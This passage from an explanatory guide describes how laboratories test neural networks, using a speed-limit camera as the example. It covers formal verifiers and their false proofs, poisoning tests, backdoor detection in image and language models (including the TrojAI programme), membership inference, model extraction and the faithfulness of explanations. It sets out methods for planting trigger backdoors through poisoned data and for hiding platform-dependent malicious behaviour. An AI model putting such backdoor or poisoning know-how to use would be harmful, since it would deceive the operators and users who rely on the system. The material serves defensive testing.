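Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the top answer for a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

A radius of 0.64 is too small for the attacker in the speed-limit plan, who can change every colour value by 8 steps. Even on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it covers a change of slightly less than 3 steps in every value.

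The guarantee is statistical because the tester has to estimate p from a sample. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9. There is still a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the stated radius is too large. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the tester can guarantee a radius of only about 1.6 at this level of confidence.

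The guaranteed radius also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover the camera if the camera runs the network just once on each image. For the guarantee to apply, the camera would have to process many noisy copies of every sign, which would probably be too slow for a moving car. The noise is also heavy, with a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, and a network usually loses accuracy on such images.

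### What current verifiers can do

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers every year. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Thirteen tools took part. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A deliberately simple tool, which runs a PGD attack and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

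These are the winner's results on some of the tasks:

| Task | Weights in each network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
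| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% depends on the mix of problems, so it can't be read as the chance that a verifier will settle a customer's question. Nearly a third of the problems come from the sentence task, whose networks are tiny, and without it the winner's share drops to 91%. Some other tasks, however, leave out the easiest problems. The size of a network is also a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers, a newer and more complicated design, are small but hard to verify, while some problems for the network with 138 million weights allow a change to only one pixel.

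The traffic-sign results are discouraging for the speed-limit camera, because no tool proved robustness for any image. The tested networks save energy by using mostly +1 and −1 as weights, so an ordinary network might do better.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them much less accurate. One such network in the competition gets 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. With a limit of 8/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35.49% of the images and ran out of time on another 1.34%, so the robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, an unusually narrow range. The leading network on RobustBench gets almost 94% of unaltered images right. A company that needs an error rate below 1% in ordinary weather is unlikely to accept the less accurate network for the sake of a proof.

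The laboratory can still run a verifier on the retrained speed-limit network after the attacks. Suppose that, of the 430 signs that survived the attacks, the verifier proves robustness for 250, finds counterexamples for 20 and is inconclusive for 160. The robust accuracy on the 1,000 signs is then between 25% and 41%, whereas the attacks alone gave only an upper estimate of 43%.

### Can a proof be wrong?

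Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, and its developer blames a last-minute bug for some of its poor performance. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. An invalid counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it. A false proof is worse, because the customer would believe that a weak network is robust.

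A tool with no recorded errors may still have given false proofs. For most problems the organisers don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than the winner. The designers of that task had removed images with known adversarial examples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, which is a good reason to check its 200 proofs independently.

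Before using a verifier, a laboratory can test it on problems with known answers. The competition includes 100 networks built from logic puzzles, half of which have a solution. Another task contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, and α,β-CROWN made its one error there. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) notes that developers usually prove the soundness of a new method by hand. Such a proof doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements the method.

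#### Rounding errors

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but the processor that runs the network rounds its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the difference between the ideal network and the running one the implementation gap.

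Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier's correct result for an idealised network can be wrong for the network deployed in the product. They also built networks that behave normally on some computing platforms and maliciously on others. Every verifier they tested missed at least some of this hidden behaviour.

An honest developer's network is unlikely to contain such a trap, and ordinary rounding matters mainly when two scores are almost equal. The laboratory can therefore require proof that the right answer's score leads by more than the rounding differences it measures on the camera. This margin would not stop a developer who deliberately hides behaviour. To detect such behaviour, the verifier would have to follow the exact precision and order of the camera's calculations, which is realistic only if the camera always performs them the same way.

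Other tools verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) offers 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers for testing these tools.

#### Checking the proof with a second program

A verifier can also write down its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. The verifier in *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) does this. Its proof is a tree of cases, in which each branch assumes that a certain neuron's sum is either negative or not. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the network's equations by them and adds up the results. If the result is impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1, the branch contains no counterexample. If this holds for every branch, no counterexample exists.

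More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. In one case PICID wrongly reported that there was no counterexample, and gaps in the written proof marked the steps where the error could have occurred. The checker does not cover PICID's first stage, which simplifies the problem.

The method is still limited to small networks. Isac and colleagues tested it on networks with 64 to 1,024 neurons, and PICID is slower than the leading verifiers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that proof size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The competition's organisers hope to require written proofs eventually. For now, a laboratory with a larger network can run two verifiers that do not share code and investigate every disagreement.

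### Do proofs about tiny changes help with safety?

A proof about tiny changes to an image may have little to do with safety in use. In one competition task, networks recognise objects indoors while the camera moves slightly. The winner proved robustness in 93 of 100 problems. However, the problems typically allow the camera to move by only a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by only 0.00025 degrees, which is less than any robot's camera moves in use.

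These proofs are also local, so each one covers a single image and its close neighbours. ISO/IEC warns that the guarantee does not extend to other images. A laboratory with proofs for 250 out of 1,000 signs can only estimate the share of all signs that could be proved robust, using the same statistics as for errors in fog.

The objection is much weaker for networks with a few meaningful inputs. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition come from research on ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is advice on whether and how to turn. An engineer can write rules for whole ranges of these inputs, for example that at certain distances and speeds the network must not output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.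 A proof covers every combination in those ranges, including ones that no tester would have thought of.

Three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a time limit of under two minutes per question. When researchers first posed the questions, some computations took days and others never finished. The 47 counterexamples are at least as useful as the 139 proofs, because each gives engineers an exact situation in which a network breaks a rule. Not every violation is dangerous, since some rules concern aircraft that are far away.

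For a neural network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. To show that two aircraft never collide, engineers have to follow the whole encounter with reachability analysis, and the result depends on their model of how aircraft move. A proof also can't help if a sensor reports the wrong distance or the engineers forgot a rule.

Laboratories can sometimes reduce an image problem to a few inputs as well. In another competition task, one network generates a picture of a car at a chosen distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together the networks have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs. The winner solved 20 of the 21 problems. The proofs apply only to pictures that the first network can generate.

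The laboratory could try something similar with fog. If a picture shows only the sign, at a single distance, the formula for simulated fog fades every pixel in the same proportion. The only input is then the density of the fog, and a verifier could try to prove that the network reads the sign correctly at every density up to a chosen limit. Such a proof would cover much larger changes than 8 steps per colour value. But it would hold only for fog that follows the formula, so the laboratory would still need photographs taken in real fog.

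## How is the security of the whole system tested?

An attacker who wants the speed-limit camera to read 30 as 80 does not have to alter images at run time. They could slip mislabelled photographs into the training data, publish a doctored network for the company's engineers to download, or break into the update server and replace the weights. A laboratory that tests the whole system therefore starts by listing the parts an attacker can reach:

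| Part | What an attacker might do | How the laboratory tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples that teach the network a hidden rule | Poison a copy of the data and retrain |
| Downloaded models and libraries | Hide malicious code or a backdoor in them | Check their origin, scan the files and search the network for backdoors |
| Stored weights | Steal or replace them | Try to read and overwrite them |
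| Query interface | Copy the network or learn about its training data | Model extraction and membership inference |
| Host software | Take control of the computer | Penetration test |

Some attackers already have access. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) cites news reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code.

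### Penetration tests and tests of the network

Penetration testers first agree with the customer which systems they may attack and then map those systems. For the camera, they would try to attack the diagnostic port, the update server and the cloud storage that holds the training photographs.

They would also examine how the software loads model files. Some common formats can contain program code as well as weights, so opening a downloaded network can be as risky as running a downloaded program. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loading mode that should block such code. In 2025 its developers disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a specially made file run commands anyway. A laboratory can find flaws like this by checking the library versions in a customer's product against public lists of known flaws.

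A penetration test can miss a backdoor in the neural network. If the company trained the network on poisoned photographs, the camera will misread signs that carry the trigger even if every server is up to date and every password is strong. Tests of the network, in turn, can miss weaknesses in the rest of the system. They may find no backdoor in version 2.3 even though anyone on the internet can replace that version with another network.

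The two teams learn more if they share their findings during the test. Suppose the penetration testers discover that a former contractor can still upload training photographs. The machine-learning testers can then measure how many poisoned photographs it would take to plant a backdoor. If the machine-learning testers find that copying the network takes 100,000 queries, the penetration testers can check whether an attacker could get around the daily query limit by opening more accounts.

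### Choosing the attacks

Two public references help testers choose attacks. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which Talluri calls authoritative, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack occurs. Testers can check their plan against these categories to find gaps, such as a lack of privacy attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base from an American non-profit organisation, arranges techniques by the steps of an attack, from gathering information to causing harm, and includes case studies. Testers can use it to plan a realistic sequence of steps, such as finding the contractor's password, uploading photographs and waiting for the next training run.

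Neither reference tells the laboratory how likely an attack is on a particular product or what result would be acceptable. They are still a better starting point than the menu of a software tool. Talluri's own toolkit has at least 37 attacks that alter inputs, but only about ten for poisoning, eight for inferring facts about the training data and three for extraction. A tester who simply ran everything in it would spend most of the time on the attacks in the previous two sections. (Language models also need tests for prompt injection, which a later section covers.)

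### What the European standard requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. It is separate from the draft cybersecurity standards for the EU AI Act. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the difference matters for laboratories:

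- Developers shall test every model and system as part of a security assessment if they release it to others. The organisations that operate the systems shall test them before deployment. Both *should* use independent testers, so a company can meet the standard without hiring a laboratory.
- Both shall analyse threats. The analysis should cover poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the outputs.
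- Developers shall publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
- Developers who offer outside customers a query interface shall protect it, for example by limiting the rate of queries.
- Developers and operators shall repeat evaluations of released models that they intend to use.

A laboratory can check some of these provisions easily. It can recalculate a file's hash in seconds, although a match shows only that the file is the one the developer released, which could still contain a backdoor. Other provisions are much harder to test. The standard requires developers to ensure that systems withstand adversarial attacks, but it doesn't specify which attacks, how strong they should be or what counts as a pass.

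A companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess systems against the standard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* listed it as still in development. Until a laboratory can obtain the final version, it has to write its own test for each provision, and its tests may differ from another laboratory's. Also in January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, which is easy to confuse with TS 104 216. TS 104 008 describes automated, continuous assessment of AI systems that change after release, and covers quality and governance as well as security.

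### Poisoning the training data on purpose

A poisoning test measures how easily an attacker could corrupt the next version of the network. For the camera, the laboratory might take batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 photographs of signs, put a small yellow square on each photograph, label them all "80" and add each batch to a separate copy of the 200,000 training photographs. It then runs the company's usual data checks, counts the poisoned photographs that get through, and trains a network on each copy.

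The main result is the attack success rate, which is the share of signs with a yellow square that the network classifies as 80, excluding actual 80 signs. The laboratory also measures accuracy on ordinary photographs, because users would quickly notice a backdoor that ruined it. As a control, like the plain stickers in the test of printed patches, the laboratory tests a network trained on clean data, because the square may cause errors just by hiding the number.

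Reese and colleagues report high success rates for attacks that poison as little as 0.005% of the training data, which would be ten of the camera's 200,000 photographs. The amount needed varies a lot with the network and the trigger, so the laboratory has to measure it for each product. Checking labels by hand may not reveal the poisoning, since some attacks alter the images subtly and leave the labels correct.

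The test requires the developer's data and training software, and retraining a large network several times can be too expensive. The test also does not show whether somebody has already poisoned the version on sale. The laboratory has to search the finished network to find that out.

### Searching a finished network for a backdoor

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a backdoor, because the 2,000 test photographs almost certainly don't contain the trigger. Most backdoor detectors use one of two methods.

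#### Recovering the trigger

The tester can try to work out a trigger from the network itself. For each possible reading t, a program looks for a small pattern that makes the network give that reading whatever the sign says:

altered image = (1 − m) × x + m × p

minimise: average of L(altered image, t) + λ × size of m

Here x is a clean photograph, p is the pattern and m is a mask with values from 0 to 1 that sets where the pattern covers the photograph. L is the loss, which is low when the network outputs t, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small masks. The program adjusts p and m with gradients, much as PGD adjusts an image, but uses the same pattern for every photograph.

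A large enough pattern will make any network give the wrong answer. Suppose the smallest pattern that makes the network answer with a given speed limit covers 10% to 15% of the photograph for most limits, but only 1% for 80. The small size for 80 is suspicious, because a backdoor lets a small pattern trigger one particular answer. The tester can then add the pattern to new photographs and check whether the network classifies them as 80.

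The search can take a long time because the program has to repeat it for many target answers. Several older detectors needed an average of 50 hours to scan one object-detection network. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds with a detector that focuses on the most promising candidates.

Language models need a different approach because words, unlike colour values, can't change by small steps. One detector searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. It tries each word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues it with the same sentence after many unrelated prompts.

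#### Classifying the weights

In the other method, the tester calculates statistics for each layer's weights without running the network. These include the average, the largest value and the eigenvalues of the weight matrices. A classifier trained on many networks with and without backdoors then uses these statistics to predict whether the network has a backdoor.

This is usually fast, but it needs a collection of similar networks already known to have or not have a backdoor. A laboratory testing one customer's camera would have to train these networks itself. The traces of a backdoor also tend to be fainter in large networks. Detection is easier if the developer started from a public network and trained it further, because the tester can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. The laboratory should ask which network the developer started from.

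### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of backdoor detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NIST and its partners built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The networks ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

In each round, research teams received some of the networks with the answers and used them to build a detector. They submitted it as a software package, which NIST ran on hidden networks using machines with no internet connection. The teams could not inspect those networks or adjust the detector during the run. NIST kept another set of networks in reserve to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden networks through repeated submissions. A laboratory could use the same design to check a detector before relying on it.

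The main score was the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen network with a backdoor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best scores listed for trigger recovery and the results of one team's weight classifier:

| Networks | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds in 2020 and 2021 | Trigger recovery | 0.91 to 0.93 |
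| Text sentiment classifiers, two rounds in 2021 | Trigger recovery | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | Trigger recovery | 0.93 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | Weight classification | 0.75 |
| Malware detectors, three rounds | Weight classification | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Language models, 2024 | Recovery of the planted output | 1.00 |

These scores are good, but a laboratory has to decide about one network rather than rank many. Real backdoors are also probably much rarer than one network in two. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean networks. If one network in 1,000 has a backdoor, the detector raises about 111 false alarms for every backdoor it finds. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a network, but isn't enough to conclude that it has a backdoor.

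The perfect score on language models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test set had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that caught all six could still miss up to 39% of similar backdoors, at 95% confidence. The backdoors were easy to detect too, because each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. When researchers took four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, on networks that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had lowered the AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

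Detectors often worked poorly outside the round they were built for, even when both rounds used image classifiers. They worked fairly well on new network designs but were very sensitive to training settings and the kind of trigger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, so a laboratory has good reason to run detectors from more than one team.

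#### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some alarms came from clean networks. A network may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". A suitable patch can succeed more than half the time against ordinary object detectors, even though nobody tampered with their training.

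This counts as a false alarm in a programme that looks for sabotage, but it is a real fault for the speed-limit company, because a vandal with the right sticker can cause the same misreading whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. It is probably the best evidence in the report that backdoor detectors can find faults that matter outside the competition. NIST and its partners built all the networks, so the scores do not measure how many products on sale contain planted backdoors.

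#### What the programme concluded

The TrojAI final report, dated January 2026, concludes that detecting backdoors is feasible but that nobody can yet remove one completely without risking harm to the network's normal performance. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success that the repair removed by the share of ordinary performance that it kept. In a snapshot of the leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time. Clean models, which have no backdoor to remove, also count towards the average score and raise it. After a repair, a laboratory should repeat the whole search for backdoors.

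Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection obsolete for them, because an attacker can use an abstract topic or the course of a conversation as a trigger. The AUC of 1.00 does not contradict this, because the models in that round had fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as outputs. The pessimism seems justified for more subtle backdoors. The report recommends that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems, and that they also check where models come from and monitor them in use.

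### Can an attacker tell whose data trained the network?

An attacker may want to find out whether a certain person's X-ray was in the training data of the pneumonia network from the first section. If all the training images came from patients at one clinic, knowing that the X-ray was among them reveals that the person was treated there. An attack that tries to find this out is called membership inference.

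The simplest membership inference attack uses the network's loss. Networks usually have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so the attacker guesses that an image with a low loss was in the training set. To measure the risk, the laboratory runs the attack on equal numbers of images from inside and outside the training set.

Average accuracy is a misleading way to report the result. Suppose an attack flags 300 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members:

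accuracy = (300 + 9,990) ÷ 20,000 = 51.45%

share of flags that are right = 300 ÷ 310 = 96.8%

The attack's accuracy of 51.45% is barely better than guessing, yet the attacker can be almost certain about 300 patients. Another attack might reach the same accuracy by doing very slightly better than guessing for every patient, which would reveal almost nothing about any of them.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a simple attack that uses a network's loss on an image to infer whether the image was in the training data. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the attack was 60% accurate overall, but it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership. It was good at recognising images that had not been in the training data, which is rarely a privacy problem.

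They recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags by mistake). In the example, these rates are 3% and 0.1%. Researchers still use this measure, for instance in *LeakBoost* (2026). Estimating such a low false-positive rate requires a lot of data. With 10,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means only ten false alarms, and the actual rate could easily be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.18%. With 1,000 non-members, the tester would expect only one false alarm.

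#### A stronger attack and its limits

Some images are easy for any network, so a low loss alone proves little. Carlini and colleagues developed an attack called LiRA that takes this into account:

1. Train many similar networks, some with the image in question and some without it.
2. Record the loss on that image for both groups and fit a bell curve to each.
3. Calculate the loss of the network under test on the same image.
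4. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that loss by the height of the "without" curve. A high ratio suggests membership.

LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, but the tester has to train all the extra networks. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes this training as the main obstacle to routine privacy audits with such attacks. Newer attacks need fewer extra networks, but most still need some.

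*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that researchers had overstated LiRA's effectiveness. Its advantage largely disappeared on networks whose developers had taken standard precautions against overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples. The share of correct flags also fell when members were rare. If only 1% of a million people are members, the attack in the example above flags 300 members and 990 non-members, so only about 23% of its flags are right.

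The images that LiRA flagged most confidently also varied between runs, while its overall ranking was more stable. A laboratory should therefore repeat the attack before telling a hospital which patients are at risk. It should also state the proportion of members it assumed. As with altered images, a stronger attack may succeed where this one failed.

### How expensive is it to copy the network?

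In model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs to a network and trains a copy on its outputs. The copy might save the attacker the cost of developing a network, or help them prepare altered images without further access to the original network.

The laboratory trains copies with different numbers of queries and measures agreement, the share of new inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer. Agreement differs from accuracy because a good copy also reproduces the original's mistakes. Results for the speed-limit network might look like this:

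| Queries | Agreement on all signs | Agreement on signs the original misreads |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained on public photographs) | 96% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 98.5% | 62% |

The first row is essential because two networks that each read 99% of signs correctly must agree on at least 98%, even if they are unrelated. An agreement of 98.5% therefore doesn't prove copying. The last column is more informative, because an unrelated network would seldom make the same mistakes. The laboratory can also attack the copy and count how many of the altered images fool the original.

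The laboratory then calculates how much money and time an attacker would need to make the queries. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, 100,000 queries take 100 days with one account and ten days with ten accounts. The laboratory should repeat the test with the network returning only a reading and no confidence scores, because the scores give the attacker more information per query.

An attacker who buys the camera faces no such limit and may not need queries. If the penetration testers can read the weights from the memory chip, they have an exact copy of the network within an afternoon, and the extraction test matters much less.

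### How serious is a finding?

Security testers usually grade software faults with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which gives a score from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker can reach the fault, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or a user's help, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores of 9 or more are critical. CVSS works well for faults such as an update server accepting weights from anyone.

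The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) suits faults in the neural network less well than software faults, because it has no field for a measured success rate. A software attack usually either works reliably or doesn't work, whereas a backdoor might work 20% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Privacy findings have a similar problem. The attack that identifies 300 of 10,000 patients exposes only 3%, which suggests a low grade, but those 300 people lose their privacy entirely. The consequences also depend on the product, since the same misreading is harmless in a photo album and dangerous in a car. The current version of CVSS has optional fields for safety, but only someone who knows what the car does with the reading can fill them in.

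A developer can often correct a software fault with a small patch and test that patch, but removing a backdoor usually means changing the network's weights. This can affect every output, so the laboratory may have to repeat the accuracy and robustness tests too.

A laboratory can keep CVSS for the software and agree on a separate scale for the network before testing starts. For each finding about the network, the laboratory would state the attack's measured success rate, the access and effort the attacker needs, the consequence in the product and whether a repair has worked. The grades should also reflect how findings combine. For example, if the update server accepts any file, the company should fix that before dealing with poisoned photographs, because an attacker who can replace the network's weights doesn't need to plant a backdoor in the training data.

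## How can an explanation be tested?

A laboratory tests whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the network's output, and whether it helps the people who read it. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The heat map from the first section might convince a doctor, but it is false because it highlights the lungs while the pneumonia network relies on a marker in the corner. A list of 400 numbers might be accurate without helping anyone who reads it.

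### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's network gives loan applicants a risk score and refuses anyone above 0.6. One applicant has missed a card payment, missed a phone bill and been in their job for less than a year. The network calculates:

score = 0.5 × max(card, phone) + 0.4 × job

Each input is 1 if the problem applies and 0 if it doesn't. One missed payment adds 0.5 and a second adds nothing, so this applicant scores 0.9 and the bank refuses the loan. It could explain the refusal in several ways:

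- Feature scores state how much each input contributed. A heat map does this for an image, with colours for the scores of pixels or regions.
- A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different output, such as "You would have got the loan after a year in your job."
- An example-based explanation points to similar cases. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) suggests telling an applicant that similar people in the training data defaulted on their loans.

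These explanations are local, which means that they concern a single output. A global explanation describes how the network works across all its inputs. (A language model can also state its reasons in words, which a later section covers.)

Most explanations of neural networks are post hoc, meaning a separate program calculates them after training. The simplest method, occlusion, removes one feature at a time and records how far the output drops. LIME creates many variations of the input and runs the network on them. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs, giving more influence to variations close to the original, and uses the weights as the feature scores.

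SHAP uses an idea from game theory. It starts with no features and adds them one by one, in every possible order:

SHAP score of a feature = average, over all orders, of the change in output when that feature is added

With many features there are far too many orders, so the software usually estimates the average. For the loan applicant, exact calculation is easy:

| Method | Missed card payment | Missed phone bill | Short time in job |
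|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

Occlusion gives each missed payment a score of 0 because the other one is still there. SHAP divides the 0.5 between them. Both calculations are correct, but an applicant who saw only the occlusion scores would wrongly conclude that the missed payments didn't matter. Without the two missed payments, the risk score would have been 0.4 and the bank would have approved the loan.

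Gradients can miss important features too. If a network is almost certain that a sign shows 30, a tiny change to the number hardly affects its confidence, so the gradient is close to zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on a path from an empty image to the real one. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that such disagreements between methods come from their different mathematical aims rather than from noise. A report should therefore name the method along with the explanation.

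#### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers

*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025) is a guide to explainability methods. It describes what users, developers, auditors and other groups want from explanations, when to consider explainability in a system's life, and how to classify the methods. It covers both models that people can understand directly and post-hoc methods, and has an annex on limitations. The document offers guidance, so a laboratory still has to choose its own measures and limits.

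The definitions in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft allow an explanation to express either a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient for choosing that decision. A justification need not have influenced the system. "The lungs show patches typical of pneumonia" could be a good justification even if the network used only the marker. If the customer wants to know what the system based its decision on, the test plan should therefore say that the laboratory is testing rationales.

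### There is usually no correct explanation to compare with

A laboratory counts misread signs by comparing the network's readings with labels. It usually has no such reference for explanations, because nobody knows which features the network used. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that most measures of feature scores therefore give only a rough idea of how explanation methods compare.

An expert's opinion can't show whether an explanation correctly describes how a network reached its result. *Künstliche Intelligenz auf dem Prüfstand* (Ma, Weicken and colleagues, 2025) shows a heat map for a network that detects skin cancer. The heat map highlights both the skin lesion and the measuring scale next to it. A dermatologist would call the scale irrelevant to cancer, but the heat map could still be correct because the network may well have used the scale. If testers scored heat maps by how well they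 matched a doctor's view, they would penalise the ones that reveal a network's reliance on irrelevant features.

Laboratories therefore test explanations indirectly, mostly by changing the input and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

### Removing features in order

Deletion removes features in the order in which the explanation ranks them, starting with the most important. If the ranking is right, the output should drop quickly. Take a model that calculates

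f = 3a + b + 0c

with every input at 1, where removing a feature means setting it to 0. The tester records the output before the first removal and after each one, then takes the mean:

| Order of removal | Outputs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| c, b, a | 4, 4, 3, 0 | 2.75 |

A lower mean is better in deletion, so the explanation that ranks a first correctly scores better. In insertion, the tester starts with every feature at 0 and restores them in order of importance, and a higher mean is better. The order a, b, c gives 0, 3, 4, 4, with a mean of 2.75, while c, b, a gives 0, 0, 1, 4, with a mean of 1.25.

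Both tests use only the order of the features. An explanation with scores of 100, 99 and 0 would do as well as one with 3, 1 and 0, although it makes b look almost as important as a. Infidelity, another measure, also checks the size of the scores. The tester changes the inputs at random many times and uses the scores to predict the effect:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in output − actual change)²

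The scores 3, 1 and 0 predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is 0. If the tester sets a and b to 0, the scores 100, 99 and 0 predict a drop of 199, but the actual drop is 4.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a much simpler check. The tester changes the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked feature by the same amount and counts how often the highest-ranked one affects the output more. A laboratory can run this in minutes, but a random ranking would pass about half the time, so a score of 60% is poor.

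### What should replace a removed feature?

In the example, 0 clearly means that a feature is absent, but images have no such value. Black pixels on a chest X-ray look like air, and a black square in the middle of a lung is unlike anything in the training images. If the output changes, the network may be reacting to the strange square rather than to the loss of information.

In the deletion test, the ranking of explanation methods can depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found this when it tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, using replacements such as noise, a single colour and local averages. A developer could therefore pick the replacement that makes its own explanations look best.

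They also proved that this happens in simple models. Suppose f = 3a + b, where a = 0.1 and b = 1. If the tester replaces features with 0, b matters more, because it contributes 1 and a contributes 0.3. If the tester adds the same amount of noise to either feature, a matters three times as much. For models of this kind, occlusion and integrated gradients score better when the tester replaces features with 0, while plain gradients score better when the tester adds noise.

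When Picard and colleagues used 11 replacements on a total of 14,000 explanations, insertion gave a much steadier ranking of the methods. But insertion starts with an image that contains only the filling, and 80% of its score came from images very unlike ordinary photographs. The steady ranking may therefore mostly show which methods quickly turn a strange image into a more normal one.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

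- An image generator can fill the gap with a plausible background. Picard and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem.
- A procedure called ROAR removes the features from the training images too and trains the network again, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained network may rely on different features from the one the customer sells.
- Picard and colleagues calculate a filling for each network that produces no activity in the layer just before the output. It removed information with less distortion than the other fillings they tried.
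- Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, compare possible fillings before the test. They replace between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measure how each filling affects the network's performance.

None of these fillings is right for every network. The laboratory should choose one in the test plan, before it sees any results, and repeat the test with at least one other.

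### Do the measures agree?

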